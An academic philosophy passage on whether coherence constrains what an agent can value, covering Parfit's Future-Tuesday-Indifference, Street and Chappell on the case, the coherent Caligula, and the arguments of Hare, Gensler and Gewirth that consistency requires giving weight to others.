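2. Now replace pain 100 with pain 1, pain 2 with pain 3, and so on up to replacing 98 with 99. Each replacement is again worse, so the odd group seems worse than the even group.
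3. The two groups can't each be worse than the other.

So dropping transitivity leaves another inconsistent set of claims. Temkin could escape it by denying that a whole becomes worse whenever we replace each of its parts with something worse. He has some reason to deny this, because he thinks how bad a pain is depends on what it is compared with. But the principle is very plausible when the pains don't affect one another, so someone who rejects transitivity has to give up something else plausible as well.

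Huemer also explains why our judgements about such cases might be unreliable. We often judge how bad something is by how strongly we recoil from it, and our feelings don't grow in proportion to large quantities. Nobody feels a thousand times more horror at a billion years of pain than at a million. The final experience in Rachels's series would last more than a billion billion times the age of the universe, so our feelings are probably a poor guide to how bad it would be. The same bias could make us undervalue the 100 million people in Z.

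This explanation supports giving up the judgement about torture more than it supports transitivity. It shows that we may be too confident that torture is worse, but not that the mild discomfort would be worse. A person who remains certain that no length of mild discomfort could be worse than torture can keep transitivity by denying one of the intermediate steps, perhaps because at some point the pain stops being unbearable.

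### What an inconsistency proof excludes

The four claims in the population paradox compare possible outcomes, so they are inconsistent in any circumstances, even if nobody could ever bring about A, A+ or Z. Ruth's two promises, by contrast, conflict only because her colleague happens to ask about the marriage.

Someone can still hold all the values behind these claims. She can care about the welfare of extra people, about equality and about people having lives far better than barely worth living, and treat each of these as a pro tanto value. The values conflict over A and Z, and she can weigh them against each other. But she can't consistently accept all four claims about which population is better, all things considered.

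The proof shows that any three of the four claims imply that the fourth is false, but it doesn't determine which claim to reject. Huemer can therefore use it to argue for the Repugnant Conclusion, and Temkin can use it to argue against transitivity. They disagree about which claims are more certain, and logic alone can't settle that.

Coherence does limit how confident she can be in all four claims. Since at least one of them is false, the probabilities she gives to each being false must add up to at least 100 per cent. If she is equally confident in all four, she can be at most 75 per cent confident in each. If she is 90 per cent confident in each, her beliefs are incoherent, because the probabilities she gives to each being false add up to only 40 per cent. She could become coherent by lowering her confidence enough in any one or more of the claims.

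A proof could rule out benign addition by itself only by deriving its negation from premises that no agent could reject. The other three claims aren't such premises, since an agent can consistently reject any one of them and accept the rest.

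## Can a fully coherent agent have bizarre or cruel aims?

The axioms of rational preference allow an agent to rank any outcome first, but a ranking leaves out most of a person's mental life. A bizarre or cruel aim might still conflict with something else the person wants or believes. Philosophers have looked for such conflicts by imagining people with outrageous aims and asking what, if anything, is wrong with them.

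### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a man who cares equally about all his future pleasures and pains, except that he is indifferent to any he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday-Indifference.

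The man has no false beliefs that could explain his choice. He knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is just a calendar convention. When he makes his plans on Monday, his preferences satisfy the axioms of decision theory. We can represent them by a utility function that subtracts one point for each unit of pain on any day except Tuesday. If the Tuesday operation involves 10 units of pain and the Wednesday one involves 2, their utilities are 0 and −2, so he prefers Tuesday. He would even prefer the Tuesday operation to a one per cent chance of the Wednesday one, which has an expected utility of −0.02.

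Parfit still thinks the man is irrational. The man prefers the worse of two pains only because it will be on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it. Parfit argues against Hume that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. He uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree.

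Parfit tolerates many other strange desires. He defends lovers who leap from a precipice at the height of their ecstasy because they want their lives to end at the best point. He also allows that someone might rationally choose the worse of two pains as a penance, or to toughen himself. He objects to the arbitrary line in the Tuesday case. He compares the man to someone who cares half as much about anything more than a year away, and who therefore chooses three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time. Another example is a man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but won't help those a mile and a quarter away. Parfit considers both men irrational because their concern changes at an arbitrary point, but he says that someone with no concern for anyone else may be deplorable without being irrational.

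Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, suggests that the Tuesday man has at least a structural fault, because people are under some rational pressure to treat like cases alike. If pain is worth avoiding on other days and feels no different on Tuesdays, he should want to avoid it on Tuesdays. A moderate Humean can accept this. But Chappell points out that the man could also treat like cases alike by ceasing to care about any future agony, which would only make his error worse.

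The requirement also depends on a judgement about which cases are alike. The man can say that pain on Tuesday differs from pain on Wednesday in a way he cares about. To answer him, we have to say that the day of the week isn't worth caring about. Broome needed the same kind of judgement to fault Herb's preferences among shares.

A dealer could take money from the man. Suppose that on Monday he has an appointment for the milder operation on Wednesday, and pays the dealer $20 to replace it with the agonising one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he cares about that day's pain again, so he pays another $20 to get the Wednesday appointment back. He has lost $40 and has the same appointment he started with. Nadia's preferences formed a cycle all along, but his changed between the two trades, and anyone whose preferences change can lose money this way. A woman who sells her house and then misses the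 town may have to pay more to buy it back, but we wouldn't call her incoherent.

### Street's two readings

The philosopher Sharon Street defends the Tuesday man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She uses the term "ideally coherent eccentric" for an imagined agent with strange or cruel aims but fully coherent attitudes. She argues that the Tuesday man seems less obviously irrational once we picture his life in vivid detail. Richard Yetter Chappell sets out her two readings of the case in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

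On one reading, which fits Parfit's description, the man's attitude changes at midnight. For most of the week he plots to make his Tuesday self suffer to spare himself smaller pains on other days, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. This complicates our reaction, because it is almost as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday. We may be objecting on moral grounds to his imposing agony on someone against that person's will.

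On the other reading, the man is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Street calls him Indy. She supposes that he goes through a regular psychological cycle, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, and that on Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, as an experienced meditator might. He has the sensation, but it doesn't distress him. On other days he is just as calm when he anticipates or remembers Tuesday's pain. It is therefore sensible for Indy to have a painful operation on a Tuesday if he needs one.

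Street concludes that a man who prefers to have operations on Tuesdays is strange but not incoherent if that preference fits everything else he cares about. She recognises no further standard by which it could be a mistake.

### Chappell's third reading

Chappell objects that Indy doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, so he is a poor example of someone indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If we locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences may therefore depend on how pain feels to him rather than on the day itself.

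To isolate the role of the day itself, Chappell imagines a man whose psychology is the same all week and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as Tuesday. If he wrongly believes that it isn't Tuesday, pain feels as agonising to him as on any other day.

| Reading | Attitude in advance | Attitude on the day | How Tuesday's pain feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at midnight | Indifferent | He minds it | As bad as on other days |
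| Indy | Indifferent | Indifferent | Less distressing than on other days |
| Chappell's reading | Indifferent | Indifferent if he knows the day | As bad as on other days if he doesn't know the day |

Chappell then offers the man a choice between two experiences, both produced by a machine:

- intense suffering on Tuesday, after we have made him believe that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain;
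- moderate suffering on Wednesday.

Anyone who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. Chappell asks whether Indy would. If he wouldn't, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and Street hasn't defended the attitude Parfit described. If he would, he is no longer the sensible person she made him out to be.

Street can accept that Indy, or someone like him, would choose the intense suffering. She claims that a person with this indifference can be coherent, and that his choice doesn't reveal any conflict among his attitudes. Knowing all the facts, he can say that the Tuesday option will be far worse to live through and that he would still rather have it. He seems to pass Worsnip's test, since it is hard to see which of these attitudes he would be disposed to give up. If we follow Fullhart and Martinez in treating his preference as a judgement that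 the Tuesday option is better, that judgement may well be false, but it doesn't contradict his belief that the Tuesday option will feel worse.

An ordinary person who talked like this would probably be incoherent. Most of us believe that pain is worth avoiding simply because of how it feels, and someone who believes that can't consistently make an exception for an identical feeling on a Tuesday. But the man in the example could instead believe that how a pain feels matters on every day except Tuesday.

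Street could also question whether the third reading is as pure as it looks. While the machine is running, the man thinks it is Wednesday and desperately wants the pain to stop, so an earlier self has again imposed agony on a later self who objects. The parallel with the midnight reading isn't exact, because his objection rests on a false belief about the day and his underlying preferences never change. But part of our horror at his choice may come from the deception.

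Chappell's example does weaken Street's case. She made indifference to pain on Tuesdays look reasonable by describing a life in which that pain isn't so bad, but in Chappell's example it is as bad as ever. The man in the example is coherent and still strikes most people as irrational. If they are right, his fault is that he ignores a reason to care about the pain, and the remaining dispute is over whether he has such a reason.

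### Does later agony give him a reason now?

In his later work, Parfit held that everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony, and he thought that even Hume agreed. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, cites Hume's remark that no quality in human nature "causes more fatal errors in our conduct" than the tendency to prefer lesser, nearer goods to greater, more remote ones. Hume's stated view was that such preferences are not contrary to reason, but Parfit infers from this and similar passages that Hume's real view was different. The inference is questionable, because Hume might have called these choices errors only because people come to regret them.

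A Humean who thinks that reasons depend on a person's present desires can't say that the Tuesday man has a reason on Monday to avoid Tuesday's agony. The philosopher David Sobel, who agrees that reasons come from desires, tried to solve this problem with a Reasons Transfer Principle. Under this principle, someone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. Sobel thinks that people in agony necessarily want it to stop, so the Tuesday man will have a reason on Tuesday to avoid the agony, and therefore has a reason on Monday to help prevent it.

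The principle is a structural constraint because it applies to later reasons of every sort. It gives the man who changes at midnight a reason on Monday to choose Wednesday for the pain, because on Tuesday he will badly want the pain to stop, but it gives Indy no such reason because he will never mind the Tuesday pain. Chappell thinks the principle still misses what is special about agony. If someone will later want to count blades of grass, or to be in agony without enjoying it, that desire gives them a reason now in the same way.

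Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues that Sobel's justification for the principle is circular. Sobel says that people who follow it serve their own concerns, but this assumes that a person's future concerns count now, which is the point in dispute. Sobel adds that a person is the same person over time, so it isn't arbitrary for all of that person's concerns to count. Shemmer replies that past concerns would then count too, yet a man who wanted a ditch two years ago to protect his house from floods has no reason to dig it now that a hurricane has destroyed the house. Restricting the principle to future reasons also fails, because a scholar who expects to lose her intellectual interests and devote herself to making money need not start working towards her fortune today.

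Shemmer classes Street among the philosophers who think that only present desires are basic sources of reasons. As a compromise, Shemmer proposes that future reasons count now when a person has good reason to keep her attitudes to the future stable, for instance because she often misjudges what she really cares about. This would apply to a reckless hiker who mistakenly says he doesn't mind the prospect of needing a wheelchair, but not to Parfit's man, who by stipulation is right about what he cares about.

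### A coherent Caligula

None of these principles rules out someone who is prudent about his own pain and cruel to everyone else. *Morality as consistency in living* (Gibbard 1999) is the usual source for the example of a coherent Caligula, named after a Roman emperor with a reputation for sadism. This Caligula's only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He makes no factual mistakes, and he would keep this aim however long he thought about it.

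An agent with cruel aims can satisfy the coherence axioms. Suppose a benevolent woman assigns each outcome a utility equal to the total welfare of other people. The axioms allow any utility function, so another agent could have hers with a minus sign in front of every number. He would rank every pair of lotteries in the opposite order, and his preferences would be exactly as coherent as hers. He would take risks to hurt people as readily as she would to help them.

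Caligula also avoids the arbitrary distinctions that Parfit objected to. He wants people to suffer as much on Tuesdays as on Wednesdays, and he wants people a mile away to suffer as much as his neighbours. He distinguishes only between himself and everyone else, as most people do in some parts of their lives.

Real cruel people usually fail by some standard of their own. A bully may want respect and get only fear, or may believe something false about what his victims deserve. We can criticise him on those grounds, but the criticism depends on what he happens to want and believe. Caligula, as the example describes him, has no frustrated aim or false belief that we could criticise in this way.

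### What Street says about his reasons

According to Street's general theory, Humean constructivism, a fact is a reason for someone to act because the judgement that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons (quoted in Guardo, *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*). The theory uses no standard outside the person's own outlook.

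The scrutiny does have some content. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, collects the requirements that Street thinks are part of making a judgement about reasons at all:

1. Someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to pursue an end can't also judge, in full awareness, that she has no reason to take what she recognises as the necessary means.
2. She can't judge that the same fact both is and isn't a reason for the same act.
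3. If she judges that only facts of a certain kind are reasons for an act, she can't count a fact that she knows to be of another kind.

Like Worsnip, Street thinks that someone who seemed to break these rules in full awareness wouldn't really hold those judgements. People can still be wrong about their reasons. Suppose Caligula judges that the only reason to do anything is the suffering it would cause. If he also treats a man's fine singing as a reason to invite him to dinner, without noticing the conflict, that second judgement doesn't survive scrutiny. And if he can cause the most misery only by appointing a particular grain inspector, he has a reason to appoint that inspector even if he doesn't know it.

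As Guardo explains, Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula could have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun. Coherence doesn't require him to give up his basic judgement that suffering is worth causing, because nothing else in his outlook counts against it. Street thinks that people mostly share reasons because they share a human nature, and that nothing guarantees that every possible agent would share them. Christine Korsgaard, by contrast, argues that every agent's standpoint contains a commitment to morality.

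Street's view doesn't imply that anyone should leave Caligula alone. A guard who cares about the victims has his own reasons to stop Caligula, by the same definition. But if Street is right, the guard can't show Caligula that he is overlooking a reason he already has.

Her main argument against realists, who believe that some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants, is that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. If selection had nothing to do with the truths realists believe in, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for our values to be mostly correct. If realists say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive those truths, they are proposing a scientific hypothesis. It has to compete with the simpler hypothesis that parents who thought they had reason to feed their children left more descendants, whether or not that belief was independently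 true.

Street has claimed that this argument succeeds from every possible point of view about reasons. If so, all agents would share at least one conclusion, constructivism itself. Guardo argues that Street can't consistently say this, because she also thinks that reasons for belief depend on the believer's standpoint. He imagines Shannon, who usually accepts the conclusion an argument supports but judges that she shouldn't accept one that would make her severely depressed. From Shannon's standpoint, one step of Street's argument fails. So even constructivism isn't compulsory for every possible agent, though Guardo thinks real-life realists do accept the standards of evidence the argument uses.

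### What realists reply

Realists can accept that Caligula is coherent and still think he is wrong about what is worth wanting. Similarly, a conspiracy theorist can fit every new fact into a consistent story and still be wrong about the world. Chappell compares failing to care about what matters to failing to fit one's beliefs to the evidence, and says that greater consistency may only make a wrong-headed person "more consistently irrational".

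Chappell also argues that Humeans treat too many desires alike. If desires give people reasons merely because people have them, then a pointless desire to be in agony gives someone as much reason as an equally strong desire to avoid it. A Humean can answer that hardly anyone has a pointless desire to be in agony, but its rarity doesn't make the conclusion any easier to believe.

The philosopher Julia Driver, who defends a form of Humean constructivism, objects that it is arbitrary to say that agony is bad for everyone if we can't explain why. Parfit replies that the most fundamental truths have no further explanation. For example, we may be unable to explain why no proposition could be both wholly true and wholly false, but this doesn't cast serious doubt on the principle. He says that he doesn't see how torturing people for fun could fail to be wrong. The comparison shows that we can reasonably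 accept a truth without an explanation, but it gives Parfit little to say to Caligula. We can't argue for long with someone who denies the principle about propositions, because we soon lose track of what he is asserting, whereas Caligula can deny that torture is wrong and still be easy to understand.

Some realists instead deny that a fully informed Caligula is possible. On their view, he can fully understand his victim's suffering only by representing it vividly in his own experience, and he can't do that without being against it. If he delights in the suffering he imagines, it feels less bad to him than it does to the victim, so he is no longer representing it accurately. A critic could reply that Caligula might imagine the pain accurately for a moment and enjoy the thought of it afterwards. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that he is ignorant, and his attitudes could still be as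 coherent as anyone's.

### Wanting a saucer of mud

We can describe and roughly follow the aims of both Caligula and the Tuesday man, but some philosophers think that an aim could be so pointless that nobody could have it. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says they want a saucer of mud. If they add that they don't want it for anything and that nothing about it appeals to them, it becomes unclear what they mean by saying they want it. Anscombe thought that a person who wants something must be able to say what is desirable about it. The puzzle disappears if the mud is a symbol of something or is pleasant to touch.

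This requirement does little to exclude cruelty. Anscombe describes Nazis who are trapped and certain to die. One of them sets up a mortar to kill a group of Jewish children, and says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. His answer is monstrous, but it tells us what he sees in the act, so we don't need to ask what it is for. She makes a similar point about Satan's resolution in *Paradise Lost* to make evil his good. If we ask him what is good about that, he can say that it keeps his will free from submission.

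Caligula can easily answer Anscombe's question if he enjoys watching people suffer or takes their suffering as proof of his power. He would have more trouble if he aimed at suffering that he would never witness or enjoy and could say nothing in its favour. He would then be much closer to the man with the saucer of mud, and much less like any cruel person we know of.

The requirement may not exclude much eccentricity either. In an example Parfit borrows from Thomas Nagel, someone wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket, just because he likes the idea. Parfit considers this an excellent whim. If liking the idea is enough, someone could want a saucer of mud for the same reason, although Anscombe would presumably ask what there was to like about it. The Tuesday man has even less to explain, because his desire to avoid pain on the other six days of the week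 is an ordinary one. He is odd because he lacks that desire about Tuesdays.

The American philosopher Warren Quinn used a similar case to question whether desires give people reasons. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), he imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he finds switched off, though not in order to hear anything. Quinn argued that this state gives him no reason to turn on radios, because he sees nothing good in doing so. He thought that ordinary desires seem to give us reasons because we see their objects as good in some way.

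The radio man may be entirely coherent. He can pursue his end efficiently and never have to want the same radio both on and off. But like Watson's squash player, he has an urge to do something he doesn't value. Street can agree with Quinn so far, since her theory starts from people's judgements about reasons and the radio man makes no such judgements. They would disagree if he came to judge, for no further reason, that he ought to turn on every silent radio. If nothing else in his outlook counted against that judgement, Street would have to say that he had a reason to turn them on, and Quinn would still want to know what was good about doing so.

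Philippa Foot, another British philosopher, applied a related thought to morality in *Moral Beliefs* (1958). Some of her contemporaries held that any principle could be a moral one if a person was committed to it in the right way. Foot denied that anyone could think clasping the hands three times in an hour was a good action, unless some special background connected it with human good or harm. She compared this with pride. A man can't be proud of the sky unless he believes, for example, that he saved it from falling.

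Foot's argument limits what can count as a moral view, but not what aims a person can have. On her account, a man can't regard clasping his hands as a virtue without some further explanation, but he could still devote his life to it. The argument also allows Caligula's aim, because he can value other people's suffering without claiming that it is morally good.

### Lewis on reasonable desires

The American philosopher David Lewis went further, with a principle about what it is to have a desire. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that an interpretation may fit everything a person does and still be wrong. Davidson had relied heavily on the presumption that people's attitudes cohere. Lewis saw that bizarre attitudes can cohere as well as ordinary ones, so he added a presumption that people have desires that would be reasonable given the lives they have lived.

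In one of Lewis's examples, a person might have a basic desire for a long life. Or she might have a basic desire for a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. If she knows she was born on a Wednesday, either desire would lead her to eat well and look both ways before crossing the road. Lewis held that we should attribute the first desire to her. On his view, a person's desires are those that the best interpretation of her includes, so if nothing else favours the stranger desire, she doesn't have it.

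Strong enough evidence can override the presumption. Suppose the Tuesday man books agonising operations on Tuesdays year after year, and turns down much milder ones on Wednesdays. This doesn't fit the hypothesis that he cares about pain equally on all days, so we have to accept a stranger one. Caligula would likewise reveal his cruel aims if he passed up wealth and safety to cause more misery. Lewis's standard is what would be reasonable given the life someone has led, so a man who grew up among murderers and flatterers may be quite easy to interpret as cruel.

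Lewis's principle therefore mainly excludes bizarre desires that would not affect how a person is disposed to behave. It may also exclude a mind in which nearly every desire is bizarre, because an interpreter needs some ordinary attitudes to start from. We can make sense of Indy partly because he deals with pain like anyone else on the other days of the week.

These may be limits on what agents can value, or only on what we can recognise as valuing. A creature with a sense that we lack might find something in a saucer of mud that attracts it as music attracts us. We wouldn't understand its explanation, but that would be a poor reason to deny that it valued the mud. If valuing requires only that the agent sees something good in the object, then valuing has a real limit, which excludes the radio man's urge but doesn't rule out any particular object. A stricter view would accept only certain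 answers to Anscombe's question, such as pleasure, health or honour. Caligula could satisfy this substantive constraint by taking pleasure in what he does.

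## Does consistency require an agent to give weight to others?

Caligula dislikes his own suffering and delights in everyone else's. The philosophers R. M. Hare, Harry Gensler and Alan Gewirth each tried to show that consistency limits how differently a person may treat himself and others.

Consistency among a person's principles isn't enough to require her to give weight to others. In *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, Sayre-McCord (1985) lists Hare and Gewirth among the philosophers who use coherence to decide which moral theories are acceptable, but he points out that a theory can be fully coherent even if none of its verdicts are attractive. So Hare and Gensler ask whether a person can accept his own act from the position of the person it is done to, while Gewirth asks what every agent must claim for herself.

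### Hare's debtors

Hare thought that moral judgements are prescriptive, meaning that someone who sincerely judges that a person ought to do something has an overriding desire for that person to do it. He also thought they are universalizable, meaning that a judgement about one case commits the speaker to the same judgement about every case with the same universal properties. A universal property is one we can describe without referring to any particular individual. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) quotes Hare's remark that it is a misuse of "ought" to say that you ought to do something but your counterpart in an identical situation ought not.

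The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes an example Hare published in 1963. Ann owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carl, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison.

1. Ben judges that he ought to send Ann to prison.
2. By universalizability, he must also judge that Carl ought to send him to prison.
3. By prescriptivity, he can sincerely judge this only if he wants Carl to do it.
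4. He doesn't want Carl to do it.
5. So he can't consistently judge that he ought to send Ann to prison.

The argument doesn't depend on Carl's existence, because Ben's judgement also covers the imaginary case in which he is in Ann's position. Hare doubted that Ben could honestly want to go to prison even in that case. A universal principle can be as specific as we like, so if Ben has red hair and Carl doesn't, Ben might try to escape the argument by saying that only red-haired creditors ought to imprison their debtors. But he would still have to accept prison in an imaginary case where he has Ann's debts and his creditor has red hair.

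We could accuse Parfit's Tuesday man of treating like cases differently only by assuming that the day of the week isn't worth caring about. Hare needs no such assumption, because the two cases he compares differ only in who occupies which position.

Line 3 relies on more than logic. It seems possible for Ben to admit that Carl ought to send him to prison and still hope that Carl won't. Hare first replied that people who don't try to do what they say they ought to do are either psychologically unable to do it or using "ought" in a weakened sense. He later acknowledged that what goes wrong varies from case to case. If weakness of will is ever compatible with using "ought" in its full sense, Ben can judge himself by the standard he applies to Ann and merely dread the result.

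### The fanatic

Line 4 is true of Ben but not of everyone. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* gives the example of a Nazi so committed to his cause that he prescribes his own extermination if he turns out to be a Jew. He makes the same judgement from every position, so he satisfies universalizability. In 1963 Hare conceded that such a fanatic, who cares more about an ideal than about his own interests, could evade the argument.

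Hare later tried to answer the fanatic with a claim about the word "I". If I suppose that I am in someone else's position, I have to suppose that I have that person's preferences. Hare held that I thereby also prescribe that those preferences be satisfied in that situation, other things being equal. The Nazi therefore has to imagine being a Jewish man who wants to live, not a Jewish version of himself who still believes in the cause, and he has to give that man's wish as much weight as if it were his own. The Nazi's ideal counts as one more preference, and letting it override stronger preferences because it is his would be a kind of egoism.

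Suppose a fanatic wants ten villagers dead, and his preference has a strength of 20. Each villager wants to live with a strength of 10. When he weighs all eleven positions equally, the total is 20 for the killings and 100 against, so he can't judge that the killings ought to take place. Hare applied the same reasoning to every moral question and arrived at a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible.

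But if five other people shared the fanatic's ideal just as strongly, the total in favour would be 120, and he would have to endorse the killings. Hare thought it possible but improbable that an ideal would be strong enough to outweigh the interests it damages. So even if his later argument succeeds, it rules out the moral claims most fanatics make, but it does not show that their aims are inconsistent in themselves.

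The claim about "I" is also hard to accept as a matter of logic. A man can ask his friends to keep his car keys from him if he gets drunk, knowing that he will want them back. He imagines having a preference and prescribes that his friends frustrate it. Hare can say that the man gives some weight to his drunken wish and more to his safety, but it isn't obvious that the man contradicts himself if he gives the wish no weight.

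According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hare needs a particular degree of identification with others. If supposing that I am Napoleon meant fully adopting his wishes, I couldn't want him to lose at Waterloo in that situation, and so couldn't want all men like Napoleon to lose. If it meant only imagining his life, I might give his wishes no weight. Hare wants me to give them the same weight as the equally strong wishes of everyone else affected, and it is unclear how the meanings of "I" and "ought" could establish that.

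He also left open which preferences count. People have preferences about matters that may never affect their own experience, such as their neighbours' sexual practices. If these count, so does the fanatic's wish for a world without the villagers. If only preferences about one's own experiences count, that wish is excluded, while the villagers' wish to avoid suffering still counts. Choosing between these options looks like a moral choice, and people who use the word "ought" in the same way could disagree about it.

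Someone who makes no moral judgements escapes both versions of the argument. Ben can say "I will send Ann to prison" without claiming that he ought to, and he then has no judgement to apply to Carl. Hare accepted that people could always avoid the constraints of morality by making no moral judgements.

### Gensler's golden rule

Gensler, in *Formal Ethics*, drew on Kant and Hare but modelled his principles on those of formal logic. A chapter called *The Golden Rule* gives his version of the rule: "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation."

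McCullough (2019), in an essay also called *The Golden Rule*, explains that being "in the same situation" includes having the other person's beliefs and desires. This addresses the familiar objection that the golden rule would permit a masochist to hurt people because he would enjoy the same treatment. The masochist has to ask whether he consents to being hurt in a situation where he hates pain.

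The rule also concerns what a person consents to now. According to The Catholic Register, Gensler would have us ask whether we are now willing to have the same thing done to us in the same situation. Suppose a mother holds a screaming toddler still for a vaccination. In the child's place she would want to get away, but she is now willing to be held still in that situation. Without this provision, the rule would forbid parents from doing almost anything their children disliked.

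Gensler's derivation relies on impartiality (evaluating similar cases similarly) and conscientiousness (keeping one's actions and wishes in harmony with one's moral beliefs). Let A be any act and X any other person.

1. If you are consistent and do A to X, you believe that it is all right to do A to X. (Conscientiousness)
2. If you are consistent and believe this, you also believe that it would be all right for someone to do A to you in the same situation. (Impartiality)
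3. If you are consistent and believe that, you consent to someone's doing A to you in the same situation. (Conscientiousness)

Now suppose that you do A to X but don't consent to the same treatment. If you were consistent, you would believe that the act is all right (line 1), believe that the reversed act is all right (line 2), and consent to it (line 3). Since you don't consent, you are inconsistent.

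The conclusion rules out a combination of act and attitude, but an agent can give up either one. A landlord who evicts a family in midwinter, but is unwilling to be evicted himself in the same situation, can become consistent by letting them stay or by hardening himself until he would accept eviction. Hare's Nazi already satisfies the rule, because he now consents to being killed himself if he were a Jew, and Gensler doesn't require him to adopt his victim's preferences. A Caligula who sincerely consented to being tortured in his victims' place would satisfy it too.

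The rule can therefore count against a particular act only if we add a fact about what people consent to. Gensler combined the rule with such a fact when he argued in 1986 that consistency more or less forces us to think abortion wrong. Wilson, in *On a Kantian Argument Against Abortion*, replied that Gensler's argument for the general principle and his application of it were both unsound.

The third premise is the least secure. Suppose a woman accepts the only vacancy at a firm, knowing that another candidate badly wants it. She thinks this is all right, and that it would be equally all right for the other candidate to take the job from her, though she would hate it. If consent means wanting something to happen or being content with it, she doesn't consent to losing the job, and premise 3 wrongly implies that she is inconsistent. If consent only means granting that the other candidate may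 take the job, premise 3 is safe, but then the rule adds little to the demand that she judge both cases alike.

A person without moral beliefs raises a problem for Premise 1, because she may evict the family without any view about whether it is all right. The premise implies that she is inconsistent for lacking that belief, although none of her beliefs and desires contradict each other. A weaker premise, that consistent people don't do what they believe is wrong, would not make her inconsistent. The version of the argument that Wilson quotes doesn't apply to her, because it starts with someone who already thinks the act is all right.

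### Gewirth's argument from agency

Gewirth wanted an argument that nobody could escape by refusing to moralise. Korsgaard argues from the value that agents place on their own humanity, whereas Gewirth starts from what they need in order to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the reasoning he first gave in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Each agent has to think as follows:

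1. I act for a purpose that I regard as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve this purpose or any other.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So all agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

"Good" in line 1 means only worth achieving by the agent's own standards, so a burglar regards his burglary as good. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through unforced and informed choice. Well-being starts with life, health and food. It also includes what people need to keep their abilities, such as protection from theft and broken promises, and what they need to expand them, such as education and self-esteem.

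The right in line 5 is prudential: the agent claims it on the basis of her own needs. It becomes a moral right in line 7, where she extends it to everyone. Gewirth concludes that every agent must believe that all agents have rights, or else contradict what she is already committed to by acting. He doesn't infer from the facts about agents that they actually have them. If his argument succeeds, Caligula is incoherent.

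Line 6 prevents an agent from claiming the right on some narrower ground. Suppose she says she has it because she is talented. She would then have to admit that she would have no right to freedom if she lost her talent. But lines 1 to 5 apply to her whether she is talented or not, so she cannot admit this. Bernard Williams, Gewirth's best-known critic on this point, accepts the last step. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he says that if a consideration is really enough to establish a conclusion in one person's case, it is enough in anyone's. He thinks the mistake comes earlier, when the agent first claims a right.

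### From needing something to having a right to it

In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends an agent's claim to a right to freedom and well-being by arguing that an agent who thinks he must have them contradicts himself if he denies that right.

1. He has to deny that other people ought to leave his freedom and well-being alone.
2. So he has to accept that they may interfere.
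3. So he has to accept that he may go without freedom and well-being.
4. This contradicts his view that he must have them.

Williams objects to the move from line 1 to line 2. We can often take a legal system's silence on a matter as permission, but Albert may think that no rules exist here at all, in which case he neither forbids nor permits interference. Williams quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who held that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and that he is too when he strikes it down. Stirner says that he defends himself, not his right, against the tiger.

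Williams adds that Albert can demand that others leave him alone while agreeing that another agent, Brenda, is equally rational to demand the same. He is agreeing only that her demand makes as much sense for her as his does for him. It doesn't follow that he has a reason to comply with it.

Gewirth raised the objection about silence against himself in 1978, and the philosopher Martin Golding later pressed it. Gewirth replied that even someone who rejects morality needs the word "ought". If Albert can save his life only by running away, he has to accept that he ought to run. Gewirth infers that Albert ought to be free to run, and therefore that other people ought not to stop him. All these uses of "ought" are prudential, so Albert doesn't have to accept any moral standard.

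The inference doesn't seem to hold in general for prudential uses of "ought". A chess player who wants to win may have to take her opponent's queen, which she can do only if the opponent leaves it where it is, but it doesn't follow that the opponent ought to leave it there. Gewirth could answer that winning at chess is optional, whereas everyone needs freedom and well-being for whatever they do. But Albert's need is still his own, even if he can't avoid it. If two shipwrecked sailors are clinging to a plank that can support only one, each ought, for his own sake, to hold on, but neither has to think that the other ought to let go.

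### Beyleveld's defence

Deryck Beyleveld's *Williams' False Dilemma* (2013) argues that Williams attacks a weaker argument than Gewirth's. Beyleveld agrees that Albert can want his own freedom without wanting Brenda's, so nothing follows for her from his wanting it. But Beyleveld says that Gewirth starts from an "ought". Anyone who pursues an end ought to take the necessary means or give up the end, and a person who rejects this doesn't understand what it is to be an agent. So Albert has to accept that he ought to defend whatever he needs in order to act at all, unless he is willing to damage his ability to act.

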